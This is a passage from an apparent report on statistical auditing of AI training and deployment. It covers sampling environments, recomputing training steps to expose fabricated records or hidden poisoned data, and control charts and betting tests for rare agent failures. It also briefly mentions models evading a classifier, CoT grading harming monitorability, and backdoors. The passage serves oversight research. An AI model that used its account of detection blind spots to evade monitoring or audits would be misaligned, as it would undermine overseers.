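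According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found a similar fault in roughly this way when it built a system to detect graded reasoning and ran it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

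Auditors should also sample by *environment*, meaning the task and simulated surroundings in which the model trains, because a flaw in an environment can affect every episode that uses it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, and a flawed one supplies only 1 episode in 20,000. A random sample of 3,000 episodes has a 14% chance of including any from that environment, whereas a sample of three from each environment is certain to include some. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier, designed so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Some of the environments were still paused at the time of the report, awaiting human review.

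### Recomputing parts of a training run

All these reviews depend on the records being genuine. A dishonest developer could edit them, and an outside auditor can rarely afford to repeat a whole training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers keep a *training transcript* containing the data in order of use, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares each result with the later checkpoint in the pair.

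The idea comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a method for developers to prove that they trained a model themselves. In this method, the auditor prioritizes checking the steps that changed the model most. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that a cheater could exploit this rule to choose which steps the auditor checked.

Later protocols therefore keep the choice secret until the records are final. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, deal with a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model:

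1. During training, the company computes a fingerprint of the record of every step, and regularly saves a full checkpoint. As well as the model, this contains everything else the next step depends on, such as the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.
2. After training, the company hands over the fingerprints, so that any later edit would show.
3. Only then does the auditor draw steps at random. *OVIG* (2026), a similar protocol, uses public random numbers that do not exist until the company has committed its evidence.
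4. For each chosen step, the auditor restores the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step, and compares the results with the records.

The chance of drawing at least one false step is calculated the same way as for a finite log. With 10 draws from 200 steps, Xia and colleagues get 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. Reaching 95% with ten false steps would take 51 draws, about a quarter of the run. The chance of detection can be higher, because the auditor also repeats the steps leading up to each one drawn.

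Recomputation could also expose poisoned documents that a developer left out of its records. Suppose the developer added 250 of them at random points in a run of 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. About 220 of the 1,000 intervals between checkpoints would contain at least one. An auditor who can repeat training exactly would have a 95% chance of detecting the omission by repeating 12 random intervals, which takes 1.2% of the run's compute. If the developer had put all 250 documents in one interval, the auditor would need to repeat 950 intervals for the same chance.

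But if the poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, the recomputed steps will match the records. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the company has honestly recorded from their scope. The auditor still has to search the dataset for poisoned documents.

### The cost of checking

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheaper test that an auditor can apply to every segment. It relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well. For each document d and checkpoint W, they calculate

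M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d. If the developer invented that checkpoint, or skipped the document, there should be no such jump. Using 1% of the data, these tests cost about 1.3% of the computation for the original training run. With GPT-2, a small language model, they exposed invented checkpoints and even small omissions.

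The test can't reveal secret additions to the training data, because the auditor doesn't have the extra documents. Repeating segments of the training run can reveal them, and Choi and colleagues suggest choosing some segments at random and others because the model changed unusually much during them. They acknowledge that both methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

Xia and colleagues measured how much time this kind of targeting saves. They ranked training steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of each update, then sampled more heavily from the top of the ranking. For two kinds of tampering with the learning rate (the setting that controls how much each step changes the model), the audit took 49% and 67% less time than with uniform sampling. For skipped updates that did not rank high, it took 38% longer. The researchers knew where the false steps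 were when they set the number of checks, but an auditor would not. The company also supplies the figures used for the ranking and could smooth them, so auditors should always choose some steps uniformly at random.

Repeating parts of a training run can expose fabrication that statistics about the run miss. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical detectors on fabricated runs that copied the statistics of genuine training, and none could tell them from honest runs. Repeating randomly chosen segments did catch them. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, repeating 29 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding a fabricated one. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again, mostly because the auditor trains a reference model for comparison. That may be acceptable for the study's models, which had at most 500,000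 parameters, but not for a leading language model.

### When the same training gives different results

When an auditor reruns a segment of training, the result may not match the record exactly, even if the developer reported it honestly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Different types of chip use different orders, and the small discrepancies grow with each training step.

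One solution is to allow a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the recomputed and recorded models by the distance the model moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is small enough. If the tolerance is too tight, the auditor will reject honest developers, and if it is too loose, a dishonest developer can hide changes in the noise. Drawing more segments doesn't fix a loose tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which is about checking AI systems with several stages, makes this point in its title.

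The alternative is to remove the noise. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models at higher precision than needed, rounded the intermediate results and shared the rounding decisions with the auditor. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Xia and colleagues have since repeated 2,100 training steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact repetition matters most for detecting small additions to the training data, since the effect of a few documents could easily fall within a tolerance.

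A dishonest developer might construct a false dataset that leads to the same final model as the real one. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the model's starting point and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, so changing a single document changes both. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates its own data during training, so there is no complete dataset to fingerprint at the start. If an episode used a live website, the auditor can repeat it with the recorded page. This tests whether the rest of the record is consistent with the page, but not whether the website ever sent it.

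### Finding runs that nobody declared

Recomputation checks only the runs that a developer discloses. To find undisclosed runs, Shavit proposes that AI chips save a fingerprint of the model in their memory at random times, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. If u is the share of chips that a secret run uses, and v is the chance that such a chip has saved a fingerprint since the last inspection round, then a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run with probability uv. The usual sample-size formula, with uv in place of the failure rate, gives the number of chips to inspect.

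Suppose a developer with 1,000 chips secretly uses 10 of them for a year, which is roughly what it would take to train GPT-3 on 2023 hardware. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors visit monthly, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance (v) of holding a fingerprint from it when inspected. Inspectors would then need to check about 243 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting the run. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

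Many existing chips lack the security features for this kind of audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests recording random samples of the data that passes between servers, then rerunning part of the computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture a computing cluster's traffic for later checks.

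## Watching a low failure rate over time

An agent that passes an audit one month may fail more often the next, because the developer has replaced the model, customers have found new uses for the agent, or a website it relies on has changed. An auditor who reads some runs every day has to tell a real rise in the failure rate from chance variation. Shewhart's control charts do this by setting a limit that the observed failure rate would rarely cross if the underlying rate had not changed.

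Without a control limit, people tend to read meaning into random ups and downs. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 1,488 charts used by the boards of 30 English hospitals. Only 6% of the charts indicated how much variation to expect from chance.

To set the limit, the auditor needs a baseline failure rate from a period when the agent was stable. In a review of control charts in health care, Woodall stresses the difference between analyzing this past data and monitoring live data afterward.

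Even a good chart will eventually raise a *false alarm*, an alarm when nothing has changed. The time it takes to detect a real change is its *detection delay*. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but detection delays longer, so a comparison of two charts is fair only if both have the same average time between false alarms.

### The usual chart and its limit

The standard chart for a failure rate is the *p-chart*. If p is the baseline rate and n is the number of reviews in each period, the usual upper limit is

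p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical random error in one period's rate, so this limit is three typical errors above the baseline.

Suppose the auditor in the running example spreads the 3,000 reviews over the month, at 100 a day, and charts the daily rate of serious failures. With a baseline of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1.05%. One failure in a day's reviews is 1%, just below the limit, so the auditor raises an alarm on any day with two or more.

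An unchanged agent has a 0.46% chance of such a day, so a false alarm occurs about every 216 days. If the failure rate rises to 5 in 1,000, the daily chance of an alarm is only 9%, and the alarm takes about 11 days on average. At that rate the agent produces about 333 serious failures a day, or about 3,700 before the alarm.

Moving the limit doesn't help much, because the number of failures in a day is a whole number. An alarm at one failure would go off every 10 or 11 days even if the agent hadn't changed. An alarm at three would give a false alarm about every 18 years, but would take 71 days to detect the fivefold rise. Grouping the reviews by week, with the limit again at three typical errors, gives an alarm at four failures in 700 reviews. False alarms then come about every 3.3 years, and detecting the rise takes 15 days.

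The p-chart can't show an improvement here either. At the baseline rate, about 90% of days have no failures, so a day without any is almost no evidence that the rate has fallen. *Surveillance of Negative Binomial and Bernoulli Processes*, a dissertation on monitoring counts and pass-or-fail results, calls p-charts unreliable when the failure rate is extremely small.

The chart is pointless for catastrophic failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a single failure in the day's sample crosses the limit, and the auditor would investigate that failure even without a chart. Even if the rate rose fivefold, reviewers would take 200 days on average to find the first failure.

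### Counting the reviews between failures

For rare failures, Benneyan (2008) suggests recording the number of cases or the amount of time between failures, instead of monthly rates. At each failure, the auditor plots the number of reviews since the previous failure. If failures become more common, these gaps shrink.

The hospital version is the *g-chart*, which plots the number of successful cases between failures. Its usual limits are useful only for detecting improvement. At 1 failure in 1,000, the average gap is 999 clean runs, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The lower limit, three standard deviations below the average, would be about −2,000, so no gap could be short enough to cross it. A gap above the upper limit of about 4,000 clean runs would suggest that the agent had improved. In their comparison, Neuburger and colleagues found that the g-chart couldn't detect increases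 in the failure rate at all.

The auditor can instead choose a lower limit from the probability of a short gap. Signaling whenever a failure comes within 50 reviews of the previous one gives a false alarm about every 215 days, almost the same as the daily p-chart. It also takes 11 days to detect the fivefold rise, so the auditor gains nothing over the p-chart. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues explain the weakness of charts that test each gap separately. Three fairly short gaps in a row are good evidence of a rise, but such a chart does not combine the evidence from successive gaps.

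*Cumulative-count charts* can use longer counts, such as the number of reviews until the third failure, after which the count restarts. For the same false-alarm rate, the auditor would raise an alarm if the third failure came within 1,284 reviews. If the failure rate rose fivefold just as a new count began, the average delay would be only 6.3 days. But if the rate rose after the current count had passed 1,284 reviews without a failure, that count could no longer trigger an alarm. The auditor would have to wait for three failures to finish it and then for at least three more, so the average delay would be 12.3 days. Saccucci and colleagues say they have never seen anyone publish this worst case, and that such charts therefore appear to perform better than they do in practice.

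### Adding up the evidence

A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence forward from one review to the next. The version for pass-or-fail results is the Bernoulli CUSUM, which Reynolds and Stoumbos studied in 1999. The auditor chooses a baseline rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that the chart should detect quickly, then keeps a running total:

- After a failure, add ln(p₁/p₀).
- After a clean run, add ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is a small negative number.
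- If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
- If it reaches the limit h, raise an alarm.

Each sum is the logarithm of the ratio used in sequential acceptance plans. With p₀ at 1 in 1,000 and p₁ at 5 in 1,000, a failure adds 1.609 and a clean run subtracts 0.004, so about 400 clean runs cancel one failure. A limit of about 3.45 gives the same false-alarm rate as the daily p-chart.

Suppose the total is zero when a failure increases it to 1.61. Over the next 150 reviews the total falls to 1.01, and then a second failure increases it to 2.62. It falls to 2.14 over another 120 reviews, and then a third failure increases it to 3.75, so the auditor raises an alarm. This can happen even if no day had more than one failure.

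An auditor keeping the chart by hand needs to update the total only when a failure occurs. At each failure, the auditor adds 402 to the total, subtracts the number of reviews since the previous failure, and raises an alarm if the result reaches about 460. In the example, the total goes from 0 to 252 and then to 534. This method is a CUSUM of the gaps between failures, and apart from the effect of a small difference in the starting total, it raises alarms at exactly the same points as the Bernoulli version. Some researchers reported that the gap version was faster, but Saccucci and colleagues traced this to the different starting totals and to errors in simulations.

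The next table compares the charts, each of which gives a false alarm about every 215 days. The delays for the CUSUM and the single-gap chart assume that neither starts with any recent evidence of a rise.

| Chart | When the auditor raises an alarm | Average delay for a fivefold rise | Serious failures in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily p-chart | Two failures in a day's 100 reviews | 11.1 days | 3,700 |
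| Single gap | A failure within 50 reviews of the last one | 11.0 days | 3,700 |
| Count to the third failure | Third failure within 1,284 reviews | 6.3 to 12.3 days | 2,100 to 4,100 |
| Bernoulli CUSUM | Total of 3.45 or more | 7.7 days | 2,600 |

Mousavi and Reynolds (2008), in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated a similar advantage for the CUSUM. They assumed the same baseline of 1 in 1,000, samples of 400 for the p-chart, and slightly correlated results. A fivefold rise took 1,262 reviews to detect with the p-chart and 909 with a CUSUM. Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008), in *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, found that the Bernoulli CUSUM nearly always beat the Sets method, which raises an alarm after several short gaps in a row between failures.

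In the running example, the CUSUM prevents about 1,100 serious failures, but 2,600 still occur before it detects the rise. Smaller rises are worse. If the rate only doubles, the CUSUM takes about 40 days to detect it, and the agent produces about 5,300 serious failures in that time. The p-chart takes 57 days. No chart can detect these rises quickly when 100 reviews a day contain so few failures.

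After the developer repairs a fault, the auditor can start the total at half the limit instead of zero, which statisticians call a *headstart*. If the repair didn't work and the rate is still five times the baseline, the headstart cuts the average delay from 7.7 days to about 5.6. It also shortens the average wait for the first false alarm, but only by about 5%. According to Saccucci and colleagues, the chemical company DuPont has run more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day with headstarts.

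### The moving average

The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) also carries evidence forward, but it remains an estimate of the current failure rate. After each review, the auditor calculates

new average = λ × result + (1 − λ) × old average

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean run. The weight λ decides how quickly old results fade. With λ at 0.01, the latest run counts for 1% of the average and a run from 100 reviews ago for about 0.4%.

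Neuburger and colleagues compared these charts for a baseline rate of 1%, with a false alarm about every 14,400 patients. The table gives the average number of patients before each chart detected a rise.

| Change in the rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 |
| 1% to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 |

They also charted deaths within 90 days of bowel cancer surgery at one hospital, where the baseline death rate was 3%. The CUSUM raised an alarm in month 9, the EWMA in month 12 and the p-chart in month 13.

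Their value of λ would not suit the running example. At a baseline of 1 in 1,000, one failure would lift the average from 0.1% to 1.1%, above a limit of three typical errors (about 0.8%). The auditor would need a smaller λ, a higher limit, or both.

The EWMA is easier to understand than the CUSUM because it is expressed as a failure rate. Few managers will know what a CUSUM total of 2.6 means. For this reason, *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* favors the EWMA for giving doctors feedback. An auditor could use a CUSUM to decide when to raise the alarm and show everyone else the EWMA.

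### Wrong baselines and related failures

The delays and false-alarm rates above assume that the auditor knows the baseline exactly. With only about three serious failures in a month's reviews, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose the true rate has always been 2 in 1,000, but the auditor happened to see few failures in the first month and set the baseline at 1 in 1,000. The p-chart will then give an alarm every 57 days and the CUSUM every 40 days, though the agent hasn't changed. The auditor should therefore collect several months of results before relying on either chart, which is difficult if the developer replaces the model every few weeks.

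The calculations also assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the effect of correlation between neighbouring results, again with a baseline of 1 in 1,000. They set up a p-chart with samples of 400 to give a false alarm every 50,739 observations when results were independent. It gave one every 32,517 observations when the correlation was 0.05 and every 14,875 when it was 0.2, and the ordinary CUSUM did no better.

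Their remedy is a CUSUM that takes the previous result into account, so a failure right after another adds less to the total. With a correlation of 0.2 and equal false-alarm rates, it detected a fivefold rise after 1,076 observations on average, compared with 1,350 for the ordinary CUSUM and 2,314 for the p-chart.

Drawing single runs at random from the whole day's log largely avoids both this problem and the design effect. A bad tool update could still cause a burst of failures one afternoon, but an alarm would be useful then, even if the long-run failure rate hasn't changed.

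### Charting an automated grader's flags

The auditor can get far more data by having a machine grade every run. The earlier grader, which catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of other runs, would flag about 726 of the day's 66,667 runs, with a typical random variation of 27. If serious failures increase fivefold, the flags rise to about 963 a day. That is well above the p-chart's limit of about 806 flags, so the auditor would almost certainly detect the rise on the first day.

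However, the number of flags would rise just as much if the grader began to flag 1.36% of good runs instead of 1%. This could happen if customers started asking for something that looks suspicious but isn't. The number of flags will also vary for reasons other than chance, as measured rates do at Pinterest, so limits calculated from chance alone will be too narrow. The auditor can see from the chart that something has changed, but people still have to read some of the flagged runs to find out what.

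### Why repeated looks mislead

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm. An auditor sometimes wants a stronger guarantee, for example before accusing a developer of letting the failure rate rise above a promised level. The usual choice is a significance test with a 5% chance of a false accusation.

The chance of a false accusation rises above that 5% if the auditor repeats the test as the data accumulate, just as extending a sample after a failure gives a bad agent extra chances to pass. For a typical test, five equally spaced looks raise it to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps looking forever is certain to get a significant result eventually.

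An *e-process* avoids this problem. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets against the claim under test. Suppose the developer claims that serious failures occur in at most 1 run in 1,000. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 5 after each failure and by 0.995/0.999 after each clean run. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1

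The bet is therefore fair, and if the true rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a stake of 1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can check the stake after every run, stop at any time, and reject the claim if the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim over the whole audit.

This method responds slowly to late changes. If the agent already fails 5 times in 1,000 when the audit starts, the stake reaches 20 after about nine days on average. But if the agent behaves as claimed for the first month, the stake typically shrinks to less than a thousandth of its starting value. The auditor must win all of that back, so a fivefold rise in the failure rate would then take almost four weeks to prove. The CUSUM avoids this by returning to zero whenever the evidence favours the baseline,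 but it loses the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm.

A compromise is to split the original stake among many bets, one starting today, one tomorrow, and so on. The total is still an e-process, and the bets that start near the change lose little before it.

### Choosing the next case from earlier results

The bets remain fair even if the auditor uses past results to decide where to look next. Zhou and colleagues use this property to audit a model for groups of inputs on which it performs badly, testing two claims at once.

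The *model's claim* is that every group making up at least a chosen share of inputs meets a minimum standard, such as 83% accuracy. Rejecting it shows that the model has a weak group somewhere. The *auditor's claim* is that the auditor's search method will settle on a weak group within a set number of cases. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it at random, and grades the model's answer. The auditor bets against the model's claim, raising the stake after each wrong answer and lowering it after each right one. After the set number of cases, the auditor also starts betting against the auditor's claim. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's claim can do better than guessing before that point, because the auditor might still learn where to look.

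They tested this on science questions, after deliberately making a model worse at chemistry, and on a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. On the notes, the system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of fact. An automated auditor that couldn't see these types still learned to concentrate on the ones with low accuracy. The best version combined this kind of search with a divided stake and a continually updated estimate of the error rate.

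Some of the audits reached a conclusion after only about 20 cases, which is plausible for a common failure. Suppose accuracy in a group is only 58% and the standard is 83%. With well-chosen bets, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by about 2.5 and each right answer by 0.7, so the stake reaches 20 after roughly 20 cases. In the chemistry experiments, an auditor who already knew which group was weak needed 15 to 25 cases.

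The same method needs many more cases when failures are rare. The weak groups in these experiments made up at least 5% of inputs. If all the serious failures in the running example fell within 5% of the runs, their rate in that group would be 2%. An auditor would need roughly 800 reviews to prove that this rate exceeded a 1% standard, even if they knew which group to read.

Passing such an audit proves little if the auditor searches badly. In the experiments, models with a weak group often passed audits that used fixed sampling plans. Zhou and colleagues say these results are mathematically correct but easy to mistake for proof that the model is reliable. An auditor can conclude that it is reliable only if their search would eventually find any weak group and has run long enough.

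### Testing whether a model has changed

A regulator who approved one version of a model may want to know whether the company is still running it. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR machine-learning conference, 2025) describes a test that uses betting to detect a change in behaviour. The test checks whether the scores of the approved model and the one now running differ by more than a chosen tolerance, not whether the failure rate is acceptable.

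The auditor sends each prompt to the approved model and the current one, and a program scores both answers for a property such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the next two will differ. If the models behave alike, the network can't profit on average. If they behave differently, it gradually learns to profit, and the auditor reports a change when the network's stake reaches 20.

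Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. For the versions of Llama 3 that had changed least, the test detected the change in almost 80% of trials, with up to 2,000 answers from each model. Larger changes took fewer answers to detect. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also trained Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to safety, and its answers became more toxic. With a strict tolerance and up to 4,000 answers, the test detected the change in every trial. In another experiment, they compared Llama 3's translations with those of a much better translation model, and the test found a difference in nearly every trial after 100 answers. So a positive result can mean that a model has improved or declined.

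The test works best when many answers change a little. Richter and colleagues say it isn't suited to isolated changes such as backdoors, and rare failures pose much the same problem. If each answer either passes or fails, and the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, an auditor would need about 2,000 prompts to prove the change even with ideal bets, and would have to grade two answers for each prompt. The auditor would also need a scoring program that can recognise the failure, which is hard to build for behaviour such as deception.

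### Control charts for deployed AI

People have worked most seriously on this kind of monitoring in medical AI. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several studies of models that declined over time. For example, models that predicted deaths in hospital worked well for more than a year on a dataset of 1.83 million patient records, then gradually became less accurate. In another study, researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it changed 25.5% of its answers. Some of those changes may have come only from randomness in how it generates answers.

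In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) tested control charts on medical images. Most of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The charts monitor a model's inputs, because a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays may give a confident answer about a picture of a knee. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far that list is from the list for a typical training image. A chart with limits at three standard deviations flags individual unusual images, and a CUSUM of the distances detects a lasting change in the mix of images.

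In a simulated stream of 100 X-rays a day, the share of unsuitable images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%. The charts detected this within two days, with few false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the test wasn't a live deployment. An auditor of rare failures should expect longer delays, because here several unsuitable images arrived every day after the change, and the charts used a distance, which carries more information than a pass or fail result. The charts also can't detect a model that starts making mistakes on ordinary X-rays.

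For language models, most of the work consists of proposals. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that monitoring a deployed model should be treated as statistical process control. Xie would record whole interactions, including the prompt, the answer and any feedback from users or tools, and score each for a property such as safety or accuracy. An alarm would go off when the scores departed from their usual pattern for long enough. The company might then send cases to human reviewers or switch off a feature, and it would have to re-establish any earlier guarantees of accuracy. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to build a reliable score for each property.

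*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes recording how often a model gives each kind of response, then measuring how far later responses depart from that record. This could reveal broad changes, but it isn't sensitive to rare failures. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, only 0.4% of responses change, and random variation in the common responses could easily hide the difference.

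The designers of such a system must also decide whether the baseline should move. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies control charts to groups of AI agents and describes two options. Fixed limits are calculated from an initial period and suit a stable system. Adaptive limits are calculated from a window of recent results and suit agents whose normal behaviour drifts. However, adaptive limits can miss a slow rise in the failure rate. If serious failures become 10% more common every month, they triple in a year, but no month looks much worse than the one before.

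## Checking the worst outputs instead of the average

Counting failures gives a nearly harmless failure the same weight as a terrible one. A grader can instead give each run a *severity score*, which is higher for more harmful runs. An auditor who looks only at the average score can easily miss the highest scores, which this section calls the tail.

Suppose system A gets a harm score of 1 in every run, while system B scores 0.9 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 100 in the other. B's average is 0.9991, so it looks slightly safer than A. A small sample is even more misleading. About 90% of random samples of 100 runs from B contain no bad run, and B's average in those samples is 0.9. In the other 10%, the average is at least 1.89, and B looks nearly twice as harmful as A.

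In the running example, suppose a minor failure scores 1, a serious one 100 and a catastrophic one 10,000. The 20 catastrophic runs then account for nearly half of the month's total score, but a random sample of 3,000 runs has a 97% chance of containing none of them.

The average can still be a good guide. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 language models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and had three models score the harm in the answers. In their summary table, ranking the models by average score or by the average of their worst 5% gives the same order, except that two neighbours swap places. No two models with averages within 10% of each other differ by more than 13% in the tail, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold there. But Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation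 Is Fragile*, reports that an earlier study by Nitsure and colleagues did find rankings that disagreed. An auditor can't know beforehand whether a system resembles the 11 models in *SHARP* or system B.

### Acceptance plans that use a measured score

When inspectors can measure a quantity such as weight or strength, they can estimate the share of bad items without finding a single one. Suppose U is the highest acceptable value. The inspector measures n items, calculates their average x̄ and their standard deviation s (a measure of spread), and accepts the batch if

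(U − x̄) / s ≥ k

This works if the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, because the distance from the average to the limit then determines the share of items beyond the limit. A limit two standard deviations above the average leaves about 2.5% of items beyond it, and three leaves about 0.1%, according to ISO (2007). If the inspector already knows the standard deviation, the chance of accepting a batch is

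Φ(√n × (z − k))

as OriginLab's *Algorithm for Acceptance Sampling Analysis* explains. Here z is the true distance from the average to the limit in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point.

The textbook chapter *Variables Sampling Plans* notes that a pass-or-fail plan needs many more items than an equivalent score-based plan. For an AQL of 1%, a rejectable rate of 5% and the usual risks, the smallest pass-or-fail plan takes 132 runs, while a score-based plan takes about 54, or 19 if the standard deviation is known. The difference is much larger for rare failures. With an AQL of 1 in 10,000 and a rejectable rate of 1 in 1,000, a pass-or-fail plan takes about 5,300 runs and a score-based plan about 145, with k at 3.37, so the score-based plan would appeal to an auditor who can only pay for 3,000 reviews.

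Suppose the auditor applies this plan to system B and treats any score above 50 as unacceptable. B exceeds 50 in 1 run in 1,000, so the plan should reject it nine times out of ten. But in 86% of samples every score is 0.9, so the standard deviation is zero and the auditor accepts B. The auditor accepts B even if the sample contains two scores of 100, because they raise the average to 2.3 and the standard deviation to 11.6, which puts the limit 4.1 standard deviations above the average. Overall, the plan accepts B more than 999 times in 1,000.

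Few systems are as extreme as B, but milder departures from the normal distribution also matter. If scores follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of higher ones, 1.8% lie more than three standard deviations above the average, about 14 times the share in a normal distribution. ISO warns about such skewed distributions and recommends checking the shape and, if necessary, transforming the data, for example by taking logarithms. No transformation can help with B, because its scores will still take only two values. And 145 scores give almost no information about the shape of the distribution at the 1-in-10,000 level.

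The standards set other conditions that AI outputs may not meet. ISO's *Sampling procedures and charts for inspection by variables for percent nonconforming* (1989), since withdrawn, required stable production from a single process. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2007) excludes batches already screened for bad items, as AI outputs are when a filter blocks the model's worst answers. ISO (2011) in principle allows score-based plans for data and records, but only if the scores are independent and normally distributed.

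*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) proposes a related method for AI products. It combines sampling with capability analysis, which manufacturers use to compare the spread of a process's output with its permitted limits.

### Three measures of the tail

An auditor can measure the tail without assuming a normal distribution.

- A *quantile* is the score that a given share of runs does not exceed. For example, 99% of runs score no higher than the 99% quantile.
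- The *share beyond a threshold* is the fraction of runs that score above a chosen value.
- The *expected shortfall* is the average score of the worst runs, such as the worst 1%. Machine-learning papers usually call it conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

If q(p) is the quantile at level p, the expected shortfall of the worst 1 − β of runs is

ES = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ q(p) dp, from p = β to p = 1

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common measure of risk in finance and energy. The measures give very different results for systems A and B.

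| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.9991 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 0.9 |
| Share of runs above 50 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1 | 10.8 |

By the 99.9% quantile, B looks safer than A, because exactly 99.9% of its runs score 0.9 and a quantile ignores everything beyond it.

The auditor can use the highest scores in a random sample to put an upper bound on a quantile. The highest of n scores is at least as high as the quantile at level β with probability at least 1 − β^n. The highest score in 2,995 runs is therefore a 95% upper confidence bound on the 99.9% quantile. With 3,000 runs, the 21st-highest score is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 99% quantile.

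Checking the share of outputs that score beyond a threshold is the same as counting failures, so the earlier sample sizes and acceptance plans apply. The auditor has to choose the threshold before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the auditor could easily set it just above the highest score and declare the sample clean.

To estimate expected shortfall, the auditor averages the highest scores in the sample, such as the top 30 of 3,000 for the worst 1%. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive its typical error, which is approximately

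standard deviation of max(score, q(β)) / ((1 − β)√n)

For B, this error is 5.7 with 3,000 runs, compared with a true value of 10.8. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true value would take about 84,000 runs. Expected shortfall is the right measure for a system like B, but the auditor still needs to find enough bad runs to estimate it.

A firm upper bound also depends on the highest possible score. If 3,000 runs all score 0.9 and the scale stops at 100, then under the rule of three, up to 1 run in 1,000 could still score 100, so the worst 1% could average 10.8. On a scale that stops at 1,000, they could average about 101, and on a scale with no maximum, their average has no upper bound.

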